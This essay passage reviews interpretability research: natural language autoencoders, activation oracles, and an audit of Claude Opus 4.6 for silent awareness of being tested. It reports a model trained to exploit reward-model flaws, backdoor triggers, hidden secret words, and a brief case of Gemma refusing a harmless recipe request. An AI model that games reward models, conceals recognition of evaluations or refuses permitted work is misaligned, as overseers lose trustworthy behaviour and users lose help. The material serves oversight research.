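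| Target | What decides which examples fit |
|---|---|
| Short answers | An instruction that researchers wrote |
| "Good" answers | Gemma's scores for its own answers |
| "Likely" answers | The probability that Gemini gives an answer |
| A chess plan | AlphaZero's preference for one line over others |

The "good" answers come from the earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim. An older version of Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the researchers trained the new word to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. When requests used the new word in place of "good", answers to "extremely good" requests averaged 3.8 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the word brought out part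 of what Gemma counts as bad. But the researchers had asked Gemma to judge quality, so the word reflects its understanding of a human category.

The "likely" answers are more interesting because English has no ordinary word for what makes Gemini prefer one phrasing to another. With the new word, Hewitt and colleagues got Gemma to produce such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. A description of this word would be more informative than a description of *~short*, because nobody knows beforehand what the description should be.

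The chess study leaves the most to the machine, but Schut and colleagues still decided that a concept is a single direction with few non-zero numbers, and they kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn quickly. Before any grandmaster saw the results, this method would have excluded concepts that take another form or need thousands of examples to learn.

### Using a concept and naming it

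Anthropologists also had to infer unnamed categories, such as the Tzeltal group of gourds and squashes, from what informants did. The chess study similarly relies on behaviour, but it tests the outsiders, grandmasters who are judged by whether their moves match AlphaZero's. This comes close to Goodenough's standard that a stranger should be able to pass as a native.

I think this makes teaching better evidence than a name, at least when the learner faces new cases. A name may fit only the passages a researcher has read, as with the "deception" feature. A learner who has only the name must guess where the category ends, and will tend to guess the human boundary. The grandmasters avoided this problem because they weren't given a name.

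A grandmaster can learn the wrong rule from examples, just as a probe can. "Look for the strangest move" might recommend the same move as AlphaZero's actual concept in most of the puzzles. A grandmaster could also solve the puzzles without seeing them as a group. The researchers could have tested for this with a pile sort, mixing unseen puzzles from several concepts and asking the grandmasters to group those that call for the same idea. If the piles matched the groupings given by AlphaZero's vectors, the grandmasters would have learned the categories as well as the moves.

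New words can be tested similarly, by how a model uses them. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small model learned embeddings for an invented noun, *wug*, and its plural. In a handful of example sentences, it generally wrote the singular after "one" and the plural after larger numbers. To pass such a test with a word for a machine's concept, a model would have to apply the word to new cases, including some where the most likely English translation would give a different answer. For *~short*, that might mean asking whether a long sentence with no content counts, as Gemma's *lack* suggests it could.

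Four world-class chess players spent hours on 13 concepts and could then apply some of them without being able to say exactly what they had learned. That may be enough to win a game, but an overseer would usually need a name for the concept as well, because a safety rule would be hard to write without one.

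## Natural language autoencoders and a model's sense of being tested

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English, without anyone having to choose a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions suggested that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it.

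### Into English and back

The method uses three copies of one model. The first, the target, is the model under study and doesn't change. The second, the verbalizer, turns one of the target's activations into text. The third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

1. The researchers run a passage through the target and store the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale every activation to length 1.
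2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation goes into the prompt in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, called the explanation.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a guess at the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that led to good guesses.

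With *a* for the original activation and *â* for the guess,

loss = average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²

To report how well a pair does, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *ā*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the pair's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The pairs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after a preliminary stage called the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

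### What back-translation can miss

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* he compares it to translating a text into another language and back. A fieldworker can check a bilingual interpreter's English the same way, by asking a second interpreter to translate it back. This check is useful because the English may be fluent even where the two languages categorize things differently.

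Suppose the first interpreter translates the Hanunóo word *malatuy* as "green", and the second translates "green" back into *malatuy*. The round trip recovers the original word, but the fieldworker doesn't learn that *malatuy* also describes a wet, brown piece of bamboo. Back-translation can't reveal this because both interpreters follow the same convention, so the fieldworker would have to show somebody the bamboo.

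The verbalizer and reconstructor learn their conventions together, and human categories shape those conventions from the start. The method is unsupervised, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it, in the sense that nobody labels the activations. But plain copies of the target model produced nonsense when asked to describe an activation, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of passages. Their prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, and suggested things to look for, such as genre and unfinished grammar. They acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

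Later training adds a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved, so the readable English comes from the researchers' choices rather than the loss. Explanations are also limited to existing words, so if English has no word for a distinction in the target, the verbalizer must use a phrase, choose the nearest word or leave the distinction out.

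### Carthage and the false summaries

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which the researchers tampered with the summaries to test how much they matter. They first ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 12% of the main training because it was the same for every activation, so it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information.

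Next, the researchers asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. Another Claude model later judged how many of the verbalizer's claims about the passages were plausible.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
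| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but almost all the claims remained false. This makes sense if false claims vary with the activation in a regular way. If a verbalizer always swapped the words "recipe" and "sermon", the reconstructor could learn to map "sermon" to the activation for a recipe.

The false summaries nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, though, and reconstruction depends mostly on the part of an explanation that describes the last word. An autoencoder trained on that part alone reached 0.67. So the false claims may have contributed little to the score. If so, the score is also weak evidence about whether the rest of a normal explanation is true.

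The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61) than the Qwen autoencoder.

### One false claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to spot confabulations, which are details the verbalizer makes up. For example, a passage about Korean historical records produced an explanation naming a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

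These checks cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can compare with the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, are more concerned with claims about what the model is doing. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, and the second could then be false without affecting the score, much as a wrong name for a feature can still score well.

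Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something close to this with a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. An outside model changed one claim in an explanation, such as replacing trademark compliance with copyright compliance. Denamganaï then checked whether the original or the altered version gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original's reconstruction was closer 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, which is not clearly better than guessing. It was closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations.

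| Change to the explanation | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim altered | 0.06° |
| Reworded lightly, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by another conversation's explanation | 23.86° |

Changing the facts therefore affected the reconstruction less than changing the wording did. One weakness is that Denamganaï had to assume the original explanations were true. The replication suggests that many of Qwen's were false, and there is no reason to expect that replacing one false claim with another would make the reconstruction worse.

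The pair doesn't seem to be using a private code. Rewriting the explanations usually did little damage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they translated them into French. This is like having a third person reword the first interpreter's English before the second interpreter sees it. The rewording rules out secret signals between the two, but the translation of *malatuy* as "green" would survive it.

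### The variance left over

About 39% of the variance in Opus 4.6's activations was lost when they were turned into text and reconstructed. Some of this may be detail that would have fitted into a longer explanation, and some may be information that the verbalizer could put into words but doesn't. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems such as 4 × 7 and found that a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer perfectly on problems of medium difficulty. But the descriptions mostly contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was.

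The rest could include distinctions with no English name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, they say a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The size of the remainder is a poor guide to its importance, because a distinction can strongly affect behaviour while accounting for very little variance.

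Researchers could subtract each reconstruction from the original activation and look for patterns in the remainder. If the same pattern appeared in passages that human readers consider unrelated, it would be a good candidate for a category without a name. The emotion researchers did something similar with their vectors for hidden emotions.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether explanations describe anything the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them and steered with the result. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, *Δ*, gave them a steering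 direction:

*a* → *a* + *α*‖*a*‖ *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

where *α* sets the strength. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The steering might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. In it, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference between the original and edited versions. Odd answers became more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

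Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, would respond to the steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Asking an activation a question

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) had already trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about a target model's activations, using questions with known answers. For instance, they told the target to act like a pirate, collected its activations and trained the oracle to answer questions about how the target would behave. Other training questions asked about the sentiment of a text or the words around a given point.

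Oracles are easy to use and matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. But the researcher's question supplies a category, as a fieldworker's question frame does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Activation Oracles*, describes the further risk that an oracle might infer that a user is Irish from several facts encoded in the target model, even though the target had not inferred it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to oracles paraphrasing nearby text.

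Verbalizers can also draw their own conclusions, but researchers don't prompt them with a question. This helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the user's message obviously suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found English translations of prompts paired with answers left in the original language. It is hard to see which question would have led them to those mismatched pairs. This is the best example so far of an autoencoder revealing a distinction researchers hadn't thought to look for, although English could easily express it.

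### Hidden motives with known names

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind such habits.

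Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. The researchers trained both tools on generic text, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it already had some knowledge of the target's training data.

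The result depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but never the motive. The autoencoders also didn't help auditors find significantly more of the habits.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it. They put the difference between each model's activations and the original model's into words, and recovered the secret word in most cases. In both studies, researchers had planted a secret that already had a name in English, so the results show that the method can reveal a hidden concept but can't show how it handles one that has no name.

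### Did Claude know it was a test?

For the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. An AI grader flagged explanations that referred to a test or benchmark. A response counted as showing awareness of being tested if the grader flagged at least one of its 50 explanations.

| Material | Responses counted as aware |
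|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Ordinary claude.ai use | under 1% |

The 4% was two sessions out of 50, and in both the user was designing evaluations. Of 16 tests, ten had a rate above 5%, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested.

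The rates depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If flags were independent, a rate of 26% would mean the grader flagged about 0.6% of individual explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and use it only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss suspicion that Claude expresses openly. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude wrote that it might be in a test, and even explanations for tokens next to such remarks showed no sign of suspicion.

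The researchers then made test prompts more realistic. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests they rewrote, although several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on six tests, and steering away lowered it.

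### Whose category is "being tested"?

The auditors chose the category and set its boundary. On one set of questions, the grader counted "a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a benchmark, as a sign of awareness. It did not count "Indian chemistry exam format", because exams were not the kind of test the auditors meant. Two of the researchers agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 explanations, so it applied their category well, but this doesn't show whether Claude distinguishes benchmarks from exams or, if it does, where it draws the line.

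Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed all the checks. It would be more active on tests than in real use, and less active once the prompts became realistic. The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers made the steering direction by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with one that didn't, which built in the auditors' category. The experiment shows that the autoencoder can report this state when researchers add it, but not that ordinary tests produce it.

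Devbunova separated purpose from layout by using all four combinations of the two, and auditors could do the same here with more properties. They can't copy real requests word for word into a test, because identical inputs give identical activations. They need cases in which one clear cue outweighs the rest, such as a benchmark question from a student who plainly wants help revising, or a natural-looking request with evidence that someone is grading the reply. The student's question should produce less of the state than the graded request if Claude represents being tested, and more if it represents benchmark formatting.

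Auditors could also check behaviour. They could find a direction that represents being tested using coding tests alone, then remove it during tests that involve chemistry questions or emails. If Claude behaves differently when it represents a situation as a test, removing the direction should change its behaviour in those tests, and change it much less in ordinary use.

Auditors could also collect activations from benchmarks, the blackmail test, school exams, job interviews, crime fiction, scam emails and everyday requests, and see which ones cluster together before naming any groups. One explanation from the blackmail test read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers took this as a sign that Claude recognised a test, but it would describe a scam email just as well. If benchmark questions grouped with school exams and the blackmail test grouped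 with scams, Claude would have two categories for what the auditors treat as one.
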